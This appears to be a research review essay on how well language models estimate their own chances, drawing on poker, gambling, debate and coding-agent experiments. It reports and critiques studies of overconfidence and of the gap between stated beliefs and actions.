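Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. There the agent did become better at comparing attempts at the same task during the first three steps, and its success rate rose from 15% to 26%. Because this agent was trained in TextWorld itself, the result shows that the method works in more than one environment, but not that an agent trained in ALFWorld would be well calibrated in TextWorld.

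A separate experiment used recordings of earlier attempts instead of live play. On shopping tasks, six formulas for the calibration reward gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 without the reward, so the choice of formula mattered little. But a forecast based only on the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.80. In ALFWorld and TextWorld, that forecast beat the trained agent's confidence, much as Lin and colleagues found with their step-count forecast.

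The models were all small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and Hathidara trained each live version only once. The training mainly changed what the models reported, and in ALFWorld better estimates did not help the agent complete more tasks. The estimates become useful when the agent or its operator acts on them, for example by abandoning an attempt or handing it to a person. Among the 10% of early steps where the ALFWorld agent was most confident, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Higher confidence within that group did not reliably mean more success, so Hathidara advises acting on a broad band of high confidence instead of only the very highest values.

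## Language models in poker and other games of hidden information

A language model's stated confidence can change without changing how the model acts. Hathidara's training, for example, made an agent's predictions more accurate but did not help it complete more household tasks. Games of hidden information are useful for studying this, because a player who can't see the opponent's cards has to estimate them and then decide how much to bet. In small games, researchers can calculate both the correct estimate and the best action. However, most poker experiments record only the bets, so they measure how boldly a model plays rather than how confident it is.

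### How boldly six models bet

In no-limit Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages, starting with three at once (the *flop*). Players bet before the flop and after each stage. A player wins the pot by having the best hand at the end or by being the only one who has not folded. Two players must make bets, called the small and big *blinds*, at the start of each hand.

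Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play six-player poker with 1,000 chips each and blinds of 5 and 10. They measured *participation*, the share of hands in which a model voluntarily put in chips before the flop, and *proactiveness*, the share in which it raised before the flop. Each model played 30 sessions of 100 hands against copies of itself and another 30 at a table with the other five models.

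Against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised before the flop in about 21%. The three most cautious models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro were in between. These differences were larger than the variation between sessions of the same model. At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 played even more boldly and Gemini more cautiously, while the other four models showed no significant change.

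### Hands won and chips won

At the mixed table, GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of all hands and Gemini won 8.1%. A player who wins many small pots can still lose more in a few large ones. Rong and colleagues report a model's average net win in the hands it won, but not its total profit or loss. Multiplying that average by the share of hands won gives the model's approximate winnings per hand played, before subtracting its losses in the other hands.

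| Model at the mixed table | Hands won | Average net win in those hands | Winnings per hand played, before losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.8% | 130 chips | 40 chips |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.2% | 168 chips | 32 chips |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 18.7% | 147 chips | 27 chips |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12.9% | 125 chips | 16 chips |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.1% | 100 chips | 12 chips |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.1% | 163 chips | 13 chips |

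GPT-5.4 made a profit unless it lost an average of about 58 chips or more in each hand it did not win. That is about twice the average loss for a player who did not win, which was about 28 chips, since the whole table's winnings came to about 141 chips per hand. GPT-5.4 may have lost that much, because it entered far more hands than the cautious models. Rong and colleagues have published the full game logs, so anyone could calculate the missing totals.

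The results against copies are even less informative about skill, because six identical players must each win about a sixth of the hands and break even overall. GPT-5.4's average win was 413 chips, compared with 28 for Gemini, but this shows only that GPT-5.4's copies played for much larger pots and lost just as much to one another. Gemini won 81% of the hands it entered and GPT-5.4 won 40%, largely because Gemini entered fewer hands while winning about the same share of all hands.

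One hand from the mixed table shows why bold betting is not evidence of overconfidence. GPT-5.4 raised with a seven and a five of different suits, and the flop didn't help its hand. It then bet 35 chips into a pot of 70, and its only remaining opponent folded. Even if GPT-5.4 always lost when called, the opponent would need to fold only 35 / (70 + 35), or one third, of the time for the bet to break even. Whether the bet was overconfident depends on how often GPT-5.4 expected the opponent to fold, and nobody asked it for that estimate.

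Entering many hands does not prove that a model seeks risk, although Rong and colleagues describe it that way. When Mikaelson and colleagues stated the odds, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, an earlier and a later model from the same developer, were close to risk-neutral. GPT-5.4 may have learned that timid opponents often fold, in which case entering more hands is correct.

### Higher stakes

Rong and colleagues then raised the big blind from 10 chips to 50, 100 and 200 while keeping each player's stack at 1,000. Most models became more cautious. With each step up, participation fell by about 4.8 percentage points for Claude, 4.7 for MiMo, 3.9 for DeepSeek, 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and 2.2 for Qwen. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, by 3.7 points per step. Gemini's play hardly changed.

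Raising the blinds changes the correct strategy as well as the stakes. A stack of 1,000 chips is worth 100 big blinds at the lowest level but only five at the highest, where one ordinary raise can commit most of a player's chips. Some of the drop in hands entered may therefore reflect good strategy rather than greater caution. In a separate test, Rong and colleagues cut one player's stack to 500 or 100 chips and kept the other stacks the same. Most models again entered fewer hands, with MiMo changing the most and Gemini hardly at all.

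A model that enters fewer hands may have lowered its estimate of its chance of winning, or it may have kept the same estimate and become more risk-averse. Rong and colleagues did not ask the models for probabilities, so their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show that the models differ consistently in aggression and that most play more cautiously when each hand costs a larger part of their stack.

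### The cost of mistakes against near-equilibrium play

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays both seats equally often cannot lose on average against any opponent. A model's losses to such a player therefore measure the total cost of its mistakes.

Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, tested models against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. A player who folded every hand would lose 750 thousandths of a big blind per hand, the average of the two blinds. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 204, GPT-5.4 lost 178, Claude Opus 4.7 lost 170 and GPT-5.5 lost 132. These were leading models in early 2026, but their play was still far from equilibrium.

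It is unclear from these losses whether the models were too bold or too timid. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 misread its cards, which was clearly not overconfidence. It held a seven and a four, and the shared cards included two more fours, so it had at least three of a kind. But it described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair. If it had estimated its chance of winning from that description, the estimate would have been far too low.

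Li and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to what they call the *decision-binding problem*. A model can explain pot odds, bluffing and the meaning of an opponent's bets, but it often applies the wrong principle to the hand it is playing. To address this, they use a program that analyses the position, retrieves relevant advice from a library written by expert players, and limits the model to a few reasonable actions. The library covers about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand.

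With this help and no further training, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 132 to 57, Claude Opus 4.6's from 204 to 80, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 170 to 87, although the last figure has a margin of error of 64. The improvement is consistent with the models having knowledge they were not using, but the library also supplied new information and ruled out some bad moves, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The results do show that a model's play can improve greatly without any training in calibration.

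### Both sides of a debate expect to win

Asking a model for a probability when nothing depends on its answer can separate its confidence from its risk preference. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) did this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, with ten models in 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds. Each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 after each of its speeches, and gave its first rating before seeing anything its opponent had written.

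On average, debaters rated their chance of winning at 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the last. Exactly one side wins each debate, so if both sides are calibrated, their estimates must average 50% over many debates, however unequal the debaters are. The overconfidence gap was thus about 23 percentage points at the start and 33 at the end. The AI judges that Prasad and Nguyen tried often gave inconsistent verdicts, both between judges and within the same judge, but this calculation does not require knowing who won.

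In 61.7% of these debates, both sides gave final ratings above 75%. Neither side had seen the other's final speech when it gave its last rating, so two calibrated debaters could occasionally both be optimistic. Prasad and Nguyen therefore overstate slightly when they call this result mathematically impossible, but their finding of overconfidence stands because calibrated debaters could not both be optimistic on average.

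Prasad and Nguyen also had each model debate a copy of itself, which removes any real difference in skill:

| Debate | Opening estimate | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, with ratings visible to both | 63.5% | 74.2% |
| Against a copy, after being told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

Telling the models that the correct probability was 50% removed the average error in their opening estimates, but the estimates still rose during the debate. Although the opening estimates averaged 50.0%, GPT-4o-mini began too high, at 57%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash too low, at 36%.

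Asking a model to consider why its opponent might win reduced the rise in its confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. The debaters were still some 20 points too confident at the end, so the prompt mainly kept confidence from rising further. *CRAwDAD* (2025) describes a similar pattern in discussions between two models about questions of cause and effect. Neither model's confidence fell below 60%, and it did not drop when a model defended its answer against criticism. Even so, the discussions corrected the first speaker in 577 cases where it had given a wrong answer with more than 90% confidence.

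The debates are good evidence of overconfidence separate from a taste for risk, because the ratings had no payoff. But the prompt told models to think of their ratings as dollar bets, so some may have used the number to show commitment. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025. Because the experiment had no reliable way to determine the winner, it can't show whether the more confident side won more often.

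### Betting on a machine that loses money

The reverse approach is to keep the odds fixed and observe how models bet. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the bet with 30% probability. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. A $10 bet returns 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, so a player who knows the odds and wants the most money should stop immediately.

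When every bet was fixed at $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, between 5% and 72% did. With variable bets, the share of their balance that the models bet rose by 58% on average after a single loss. Under fixed betting it rose by 10%, only because the balance had shrunk.

Larger bets lead to bankruptcy faster, so Lee and colleagues ran a control with three of the models. One group of games required the maximum bet every round, and the other allowed any bet up to the same maximum. Bankruptcy was still more common when the models could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though they often bet less than the maximum. In those games, they played longer and made many moderate losing bets.

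A further experiment with Llama-3.1-8B suggests that bankruptcy depends on being able to change the bet after a loss. The model went bankrupt in 2% of games with a fixed stake of $70, in 5% when it chose one stake at the start, and in 85% when it could choose again every round. The rules may exaggerate this difference, because a player who loses $70 of $100 can no longer cover another $70 bet in full. The fixed-stake games also often ended at the first loss or before any bet.

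These results do not clearly show whether the models preferred risk or misjudged the odds. Some of the prompts left out the chance of winning, so a model may have overestimated it. A model that raises its bet after a loss may falsely believe that a win has become more likely, or it may accept a worse gamble to recover its money. Lee and colleagues found language expressing such false beliefs in the models' written reasoning under the same conditions where the models took the most risk.

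A second game separates them better. In each round, the models could leave or choose one of three gambles that lost money on average. The most and least variable gambles had the same expected loss, so switching between them could not improve a model's average result. When a prompt asked the models to set themselves a target, the share choosing the most variable gamble rose from 26–32% to 38–42%, and the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to 36%. Telling the models to maximise the reward had almost no effect on bankruptcy.

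A target can make bets with more variable outcomes sensible, just as a losing Go program should seek complications. When every bet loses money on average, a player who needs to double its balance has a better chance with a few large bets than with many small ones, because the losses add up over repeated bets. But the models did not treat their targets as a reason to stop, and they raised them during play in 25% to 37% of games, counting only explicit goals. Their risk-taking therefore changed with the wording of the prompt, with no sign that their knowledge of the odds did. These were small or older models, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

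### Comparing a model's beliefs with the correct ones

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) measured both the beliefs and the actions of three open models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B, OLMo-2-13B and Mistral-Nemo) in five small games. Kuhn poker uses three cards and one round of betting, and Leduc poker adds a shared card and another round. In Goofspiel the players bid cards simultaneously, in Liar's Dice they make claims about hidden dice, and in Dark Hex they try to connect two sides of a board without seeing each other's pieces. Each model played 1,000 hands per random seed against each of four opponents, using ten seeds.

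At every decision, the program first asked the model for an action. It then asked separately for the probability of each possible hidden state, such as each card the opponent might hold. Kingston and colleagues compared these beliefs with the *equilibrium posterior*, the probabilities that follow from Bayes' rule if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They measured the difference as *total variation distance*:

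TVD = ½ Σ<sub>x</sub> |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for state *x* and *q*(*x*) is the correct probability. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when no state is possible under both. It equals the amount of probability the model would have to move between states to make its belief correct.

Kuhn poker gives a simple example. The cards are a jack, a queen and a king, and each player puts in one chip at the start. A player with the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king, with equal probability. In equilibrium, the opponent bets with the jack a third as often as with the king, so after a bet the chance of a jack falls from 50% to 25%. A player who still says 50% is at a distance of

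½ (|0.50 − 0.25| + |0.50 − 0.75|) = 0.25

That player is overconfident, because the queen beats only the jack. Total variation distance measures the size of an error but not its direction, so a player who says there is no chance of a jack is also 0.25 away, despite being underconfident.

The models' average distances were between 0.250 and 0.288. The table compares them with two simple alternatives. One gives every state the same probability, and the other keeps the equilibrium posterior from the model's first decision throughout the hand. The table also shows the average probability that the model put on a best action for its own stated belief, and the chance that a random action would be a best action.

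| Model | Distance of stated belief | Equal probabilities | Correct at first, never revised | Action fits stated belief | Random action fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.250 | 0.353 | 0.175 | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.283 | 0.349 | 0.180 | 39.0% | 36.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.288 | 0.342 | 0.167 | 43.1% | 37.5% |

On average, all three models were less accurate than the belief that starts correct and is never revised, even though the prompt explained how to update in three steps. Much of their accuracy came from the first decision of each hand, where the starting probabilities are often correct. At later decisions, their distance rose to between 0.420 and 0.428. At those decisions, Qwen was closer than the unrevised belief (0.420 against 0.491), and the other two were about level with it.

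The models were somewhat better calibrated than a player who gives every state equal probability. In Kuhn poker, each model's calibration error was 0.10 to 0.17 lower than that player's. Qwen was better calibrated than this player in 13 of the 14 combinations of game and opponent with usable data, OLMo in 9 of 13 and Mistral in 8 of 14. This is a low standard, and the results don't show whether the models overestimated their chances of winning, because Kingston and colleagues asked about hidden states and did not report a signed gap.

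The reference also assumes an equilibrium opponent, but one of the four opponents always bet, so its bets revealed nothing about its cards. A player holding the queen against that opponent is right to still say 50%, yet the method counts this as an error of 0.25. The belief prompt told the models to assume an opponent that could not be exploited, so the scores measure how well the models followed that assumption more than how well they read the player they faced.

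### When actions do not follow beliefs

The models' actions matched their stated beliefs only slightly more often than chance, partly because they sometimes played the same action whatever they could see, as OLMo did with every card in Kuhn poker. Among combinations in which the action did vary with the state, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 above for Mistral, but 4 below for OLMo. The models followed their more accurate beliefs no more consistently than their less accurate ones.

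The method may explain some of these results. The belief prompt described the opponent but the action prompt did not, so a model could have acted on a different belief from the one it later stated. Kingston and colleagues also used only one prompt format. Whether a model's play varied depended strongly on the settings, and OLMo's play in Kuhn poker stopped being constant when they added a little randomness to its choice of words. Even then, agreement between beliefs and actions remained low. All three models are also far smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

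A gap of this kind limits what better calibration can achieve. Suppose that in Kuhn poker an opponent bluffs with the jack half as often as in equilibrium. After a bet, the chance that the queen wins is then 1/7, or about 14%. Calling costs one chip and wins three, so it is worth on average

3 × 1/7 − 1 × 6/7 ≈ −0.43 chips

A model that estimates a 50% chance of winning calls, because at those odds calling would gain one chip on average. Training might correct its estimate to 14%, at which calling loses an average of 0.43 chips. If the model acts on its estimate, it will now fold and avoid that loss. If it acts on its estimate in only one decision out of four and calls regardless in the others, it will still lose 0.32 chips on average and play nearly as recklessly as before, even though its estimates are almost perfectly calibrated.

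In a Go program, the search that selects the move uses the value estimate, so KataGo's misjudgment of rings leads it to neglect them. A language model can produce a probability and an action as separate pieces of text, and its design doesn't force the action to depend on the probability. Training that rewards only the probability may therefore leave the action unchanged.

Some evidence suggests the same separation exists inside the models. Sobotka and colleagues (2026), cited by Kingston and colleagues, could read facts about a game from a model's internal activity, but altering those representations only partly changed the model's moves. Lee and colleagues found internal features in two small models that predicted risky betting, yet changing those features did not change the size of the bets. A different adjustment, based on the contrast between the models' high and low bets, did change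 bet size.

The gap varies by task. In Barkan and colleagues' programming contracts, the models' decisions largely followed their stated chances, so better calibration should have improved those decisions. But those models only had to compare one number with 50%. A poker player has to combine beliefs about hidden cards with the size of the pot and the opponent's likely replies, so there are more ways for a correct belief to lead to the wrong action.

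Better calibration can also call for bolder play. If Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised its three fours, it should have bet more. Replacing a model's belief with the correct one would show whether the belief caused its bad play. Gao and colleagues (2026), whose work Kingston and colleagues summarise, did something similar in Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies. They showed the agents a separately calculated set of beliefs, and the agents chose the target those beliefs ranked highest only about 21% of the time. That figure is a lower bound on how much the agents used the beliefs, since a player can have good reasons to choose someone else.

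## Language-model agents predicting their own success

An agent's confidence can be checked more reliably in programming tasks than in poker, because hidden tests determine whether its code works. Researchers have asked coding agents to estimate their chance of success and compared the estimates with the test results. The estimates are usually far too high, but not for every model or at every stage of the work.

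### Estimates before and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changing 107 lines across four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent running the same model estimated the first agent's chance of success before and after the attempt. Before the attempt, it saw the task and the existing code. Afterwards, it also saw the *patch*, the changes that the first agent proposed. It could read and search files but could not run the tests.

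| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before the work | Estimate after the work | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at 70% or above. If 28% of tasks succeed, the average for these three models, a calibrated forecaster could give such high estimates to at most 17% of the failed tasks. At least 70% of the tasks it rated this highly would have to succeed, so they could make up at most 40% of all tasks. Highly rated failures would then be at most 12% of all tasks, out of the 72% that fail. The opposite error was much rarer, with only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks below 30%.

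The estimates also fail the usefulness standard for Brier scores, where lower is better. None of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, for any of the three models, scored better than always forecasting that model's success rate. For GPT, always forecasting its 35% success rate would score 0.23, while its own estimates scored 0.33 before the work and 0.40 after it.

Hidden tests sometimes reject correct code, which would make an agent look overconfident when it was right. For this to explain GPT's whole gap, 73% of its patches would have to be correct and the tests would have to reject more than half of those. Such errors may explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

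### Telling good patches from bad ones

The estimates barely separated successes from failures. The table gives the AUROC for each method, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| Model | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
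| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

Only one of the seven intervals lies entirely above 0.5, the value expected from guessing. The experiment had 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, which was enough to show that the estimates were too high but not enough to rank the methods.

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before starting a task than after finishing it, even though they had less information. None of these differences is statistically significant, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% before the work, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewer who saw the finished patch found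 its logic sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. This fits the explanation, but a single case chosen after the result was known cannot confirm it.

### Doubt in the middle of a task

Estimates made during a run are the best evidence against a uniform upward bias. Kaddour and colleagues showed the estimating agent the record of each run at three points.

| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate at 25% of steps | At 50% | At 75% |
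|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |

Claude was 31 points overconfident a quarter of the way through a run and 10 points underconfident at three quarters. Once the patch was finished, a reviewer using the same model was overconfident again, by 34 points. The model's estimate therefore depends heavily on what it sees and what it is asked. The prompt used during the work included an instruction to consider signs of confusion, and an unfinished run may show many of these even when it will succeed.

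This growing doubt did not help predict which runs would fail. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but average confidence in runs that would succeed stayed within five points of the average in runs that would fail. Claude's confidence fell by 46 points in successful runs and 38 points in failed ones, so an operator who stopped the runs with the steepest falls would have tended to stop the wrong ones. Gemini was the exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, though its estimates remained 45 points too high.

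An operator would also have trouble using these checkpoints, because nobody knows during a run when it is three quarters finished. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring after a fixed number of steps, but the easy runs then dropped out of the later measurements. In Kaddour's design, every run counts at every checkpoint, so the mix of easy and hard tasks stays the same.

### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

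A reviewer who asks whether a patch is correct may look mainly for reasons to approve it. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told some reviewers to search for bugs, missed cases and other faults before giving an estimate. This lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The reviews took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23.

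One task required a fix to a library catalogue so that search results would include an extra identifier, and the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had seen a small, sensible addition and estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. The reviewer looking for bugs traced the data further through the program, found that another part would still omit the identifier, and estimated 25%.

In this case, searching for bugs produced new information. But the instruction to search might also lower every estimate by the same amount. That would improve calibration when estimates are too high, but it wouldn't help identify the bad patches. To distinguish the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

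For GPT, the estimates fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones, so the instruction mostly just lowered all the estimates by about the same amount. Correcting the ordinary reviewer's estimates with Platt scaling reduced the calibration error much further, to 0.01. An error that small on 100 tasks probably means the correction was fitted and tested on the same tasks. For Gemini, the estimates fell by 5 points on working patches and 18 on failed ones, and for Claude by 8 and 16. These differences suggest that the bug search helped both models recognise bad patches, but neither is statistically significant (*p* = 0.18 and 0.09).

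The instruction also made the models disagree more. An estimate above 50% counts here as a prediction of success. Before starting work, the three models, each from a different company, all predicted the same result for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After the bug search, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those predictions were correct.

### Other models and other tasks

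Besides offering models programming contracts, Barkan and colleagues ran two other experiments. In one, models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems without attempting them first. The researchers warned them in the prompt that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. Every model still overestimated its success rate, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, although most were better than chance at telling which problems they would solve. Overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose among the Claude models, but not among the GPT or Llama models.

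These models had to answer without hidden reasoning, because a model that reasoned first might solve the problem before predicting whether it could. The third experiment removed this restriction. Ten models worked on 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is easier than SWE-bench Pro, and estimated their chance of success after every action. All ten were overconfident, and the reasoning models did no better than the others.

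In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour's Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of Barkan's ten models, became substantially less overconfident. The two experiments used different models and tasks. Barkan and colleagues also got their estimates from the agent doing the work, while Kaddour got them from a second agent reading the record. An agent may find its own reasoning more convincing than an outside reader does, but nobody has compared the two kinds of estimate on the same runs.

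*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested five models as agents on simulated shopping, household chores and websites. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Every model's stated confidence was higher than its success rate on every set of tasks. GPT-5.1's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

Those figures probably exaggerate the overconfidence. The agents estimated the chance that their latest action would make progress, but Matsnev compared those estimates with whether the whole task succeeded. An agent can be right that opening a cupboard is a useful step even if it never finds the mug it is looking for. The reliability diagrams use only the last action of each run, when making progress is closest to completing the task, but a run that reaches its step limit can end on a sensible action and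 still fail.

Matsnev mainly asked whether agents notice when a request leaves out something they need, such as the colour of a shirt. A single confidence figure cannot separate an agent's doubt about its own ability from its doubt about the user's instructions. Agents therefore also had to estimate how incomplete the request was, and to ask for clarification when this estimate reached 0.5. In two of the task sets, half of the tasks had details missing.

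The extra estimate raised the agents' average F1 score for asking clarifying questions on household tasks from 0.39 to 0.68. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. An agent that always asked would score 0.67, because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete request. Accuracy is better evidence of progress, as the agents correctly classified 68% of household requests as complete or incomplete, compared with 50% for an agent that always asks. On shopping tasks they classified only 49% correctly, and GPT-5.1 asked about roughly one incomplete request in ten.

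### What agents learn from failing

Overconfidence would matter less if agents corrected it after a few failures. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row and kept all earlier offers, attempts and results in view. They drew half the contracts from tasks every model could solve and half from tasks every model failed. A model that accepted everything would break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

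On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was still above 50%, even though each had been failing about half the time. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and it continued to make almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers. Its profits rose, although it was no better than at the start at telling which contracts it would succeed on.

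A small change in confidence can have this effect if it moves many estimates past a threshold. Suppose a cautious model accepts a contract only if it estimates its chance of success at above 75%, and most of its estimates are near 80%. Lowering them all by 10 points makes it decline most contracts, even though the new estimates are still too optimistic. Barkan and colleagues looked for such a threshold in each model's decisions, allowing it to vary with the money the model had already made. A threshold explained nearly all the decisions, which is good evidence that the stated estimates reflect something the models act on.

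### Later models

Kaddour's three models were among the leading ones at the start of 2026, but companies have since released several stronger generations. *Blind Spots*, a newer comparison of small and frontier models, reports overestimates of 13 to 41 points. Each model saw only the written instruction for a task and gave five estimates, which the researchers averaged, so random variation in a single answer cannot explain the result.

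*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports a preliminary test in which some models overrated their own work and one usually underrated it. Agents rewrote existing programs without seeing the original code, then scored their work from 0 to 100. The official score was the share of hidden tests that the new program passed. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. It gave itself 86% on two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

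This does not necessarily mean that Opus 5 understands its own work better. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 tended to give themselves about 80% whatever the result, but they actually averaged 65% and 61%. Opus 5 passed an average of 97% of the tests in these studies. A model that always gave itself 85% would look 20 points overconfident if it averaged 65% and 12 points underconfident if it averaged 97%. On one especially hard program, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70%, but scored 7% and 14.5%. Because the self-scores are not probabilities, they measure a related error rather than calibration in the strict sense.

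Overconfidence returns on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it believed it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed those that were already solved or had no clear true-or-false answer, leaving 87. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of these. It settled 9 in nearly three weeks, with many copies running in parallel.

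| Model's estimate | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The AUROC was 0.71, so the estimates were somewhat useful for deciding which conjectures to try first. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or above, compared with 5 of the other 70. The ranking is less certain than these figures suggest, because the nine solved problems included one group of three related problems and another of two. Khaitan and colleagues observe that the model often mistook a plausible reduction of the problem for a complete proof.

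The model picked these conjectures because it rated them highly. Selecting this way can favor overestimates, a problem known as the optimizer's curse, but calibrated estimates would not have suffered from it. The conclusion applies only to problems the model considered promising, since it may have been accurate, or even too pessimistic, about the conjectures it left out.

### Predicting the world and predicting oneself

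A language model could do well in a tournament for forecasting election results or economic figures and still misjudge its own work. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, which shows that a model can assign accurate probabilities to facts outside itself. Doing well in a tournament would not prove that a model is calibrated even about the world, because tournaments often rank forecasters by Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, the ability to separate events that happen from those that don't.

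One likely reason for a difference is that text written before a model's training shows how often governments fall or prices rise, but can't show how often that model fixes software bugs. That rate also changes with the model's tools and time limit. The contract experiment suggests that missing evidence is only part of the explanation, because models that could see their own record still overestimated their chances of success.

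A second reason is that the same gap in an agent's knowledge can cause a mistake and hide it, whereas a forecaster's ignorance does not usually affect the outcome of an election. Suppose 30 of an agent's 100 patches are correct, and a reviewer approves 27 of those. If the reviewer finds the fault in half of the 70 bad patches, it approves the other 35, and 44% of its 62 approvals are correct. But a reviewer with the same gaps as the agent might find the fault in only 7 of the bad patches. It would then approve 90 patches, of which 30% are correct, the same rate as before the review.

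Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's patches on 25 tasks, and both models were overconfident about both sets. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini rated GPT's patches higher than its own, at 91% against 72%. The overconfidence therefore seems to come from underestimating how hard software problems are, or from finding wrong patches convincing, at least as much as from a model's high opinion of itself.

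Models can also underrate themselves. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a task would take them, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated the time they needed. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 predicted an average of 72 minutes and finished in 17.5. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes and took 85, but its estimate was close partly by luck, since both models guessed about an hour and a half for most tasks. An agent that overrates the quality of its work but underrates its speed does not have a general bias in its own favour. It may be repeating a typical figure for that kind of task, which can be too high or too low.

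### People and models on the same questions

Overconfidence is common in people too. Cash and colleagues (2025), whose study Barkan and colleagues summarise, compared people with models by asking both the same trivia questions and having both interpret the same hand-drawn pictures. Both estimated their confidence before and after answering. The models' estimates were typically at least as accurate as people's. Many of the models were more overconfident after answering than before, much as the Claude Sonnet models were on long programming tasks.

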